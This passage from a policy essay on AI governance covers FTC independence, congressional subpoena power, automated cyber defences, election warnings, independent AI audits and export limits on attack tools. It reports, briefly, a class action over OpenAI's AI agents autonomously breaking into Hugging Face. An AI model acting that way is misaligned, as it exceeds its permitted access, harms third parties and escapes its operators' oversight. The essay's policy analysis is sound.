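The FTC's independence is also in doubt. Trump dismissed its two Democratic commissioners in March 2025. That August, a federal judge blocked the FTC's demand for documents from Media Matters, a left-leaning group that had criticised X, because it was probably retaliation for the group's speech. A company that has annoyed the president therefore can't assume that an FTC investigation is only about consumers. But this doesn't show that the AI inquiry is improper, and the FTC is investigating more than one company.

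Private lawsuits are another way to obtain evidence. Duball describes a class action against OpenAI over its AI agents' break-in at Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. The plaintiffs argue that the agents' autonomy doesn't relieve OpenAI of responsibility. A ruling on that point could matter for companies whose agents cause damage by themselves, but it would be less relevant when a criminal tricks a developer's model.

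### What the new Congress can do

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and take control in January 2027. Their committee majorities will then be able to subpoena records that agencies and companies have kept back. The law firm WilmerHale expects AI to be at the top of their agenda.

Congressional committees could start by asking CISA how many federal agencies attackers have entered with agentic offensive frameworks, a number it hasn't disclosed. They could also ask officials which agency now warns states about foreign propaganda, and whether the six companies have hired the outside assessors the accord calls for. If committees review the secret testing system, they could examine the sensitive parts in private.

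Partisan hearings can still produce useful evidence. Researchers got access to the EU's decision against X, for example, only because House Republicans released it. Democrats may be just as selective in what they release about Trump's cuts.

Passing laws will be harder. Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the outgoing House, told reporters that technology had "rendered obsolete" the proposals of an earlier House task force on AI. According to the newsletter Transformer, strong AI legislation became much more likely after the election. But Trump still opposes new federal rules, and Congress would need a two-thirds vote in each house to override his veto.

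### Proposals for reform

The FBI advises containing attacks automatically, but Constantin reports that it wants people to approve payments. This makes sense, because staff can restore an account that software wrongly locked but may never recover a payment. The bureau also wants companies to replace permanent machine credentials, according to Constantin.

However, an attacker who knows what triggers an automatic defence could use it to make a hospital disconnect its own computers, or to lock election staff out on the night of the count. Mistakes can be just as damaging. In July 2024 a faulty automatic update from CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and disrupted hospitals and airlines. Organisations can limit the danger by letting software cancel a single login immediately but requiring a person to approve the shutdown of an essential system, which means having someone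 available at all hours.

Before a campaign begins, governments could also agree on rules for warning voters. In Canada, five senior civil servants can announce a serious threat to an election without ministers' approval. They made no announcement in 2019 or 2021, although a later public inquiry found that foreign governments had tried to interfere. Before the 2025 election, officials held regular briefings and disclosed that an account linked to the Chinese government had spread posts about Prime Minister Mark Carney, who won weeks later.

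A governing party could call a true but damaging story foreign propaganda. Canada's model depends on civil servants the public and the opposition trust, but an American president can replace the heads of most agencies. A warning would be harder to abuse if officials had to brief all the main parties, publish their evidence and say only who runs the accounts. In Talarico's case, they could have identified the Russian operation without judging whether the accusation was true. These rules wouldn't stop officials from staying silent when a foreign campaign helps their own side.

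Secure channels between companies and agencies would help investigators connect accounts on different services, as Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta did with Storm-2035. But they would also give officials a private way to put pressure on companies. To limit this, agencies could forbid requests to remove lawful posts, record every message and publish the record after the election. The record would still miss threats that nobody writes down, and a company under investigation may understand what the government wants without being threatened.

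Independent audits have unusually wide support. *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026) compares plans published by Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. All three want independent testing and a US-led body, but they disagree about the US government's role. Illinois will require annual audits of large developers from 2028.

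If an AI company chooses and pays its own auditor, the auditor has a reason not to upset it. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks selling mortgage investments paid credit-rating agencies to rate them, and the agencies gave top ratings to investments that later failed. A government could choose the auditors instead, but the governing party might then use them to influence how chatbots answer political questions. Lawmakers could reduce that risk by limiting audits to security and misuse detection.

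Limits on releasing attack tools are the hardest proposal to make work. In 2013 the Wassenaar Arrangement, an export-control agreement among about 40 countries but not China, put software for breaking into computers on its control list. Security researchers objected that the wording could stop them from sharing details of flaws and helping victims abroad, and the members added exceptions in 2017.

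ARTEX shows why it is difficult to decide when a rule should apply. People had already copied the code by the time CrowdStrike reported the bank attacks, so a rule that applied only after evidence of crime would have come too late. A rule that applied before release would have covered ARTEX, but also many of the programs that penetration testers use. Code-sharing sites could give verified defenders early access to the most dangerous tools, but a developer who disagreed could publish the code elsewhere.
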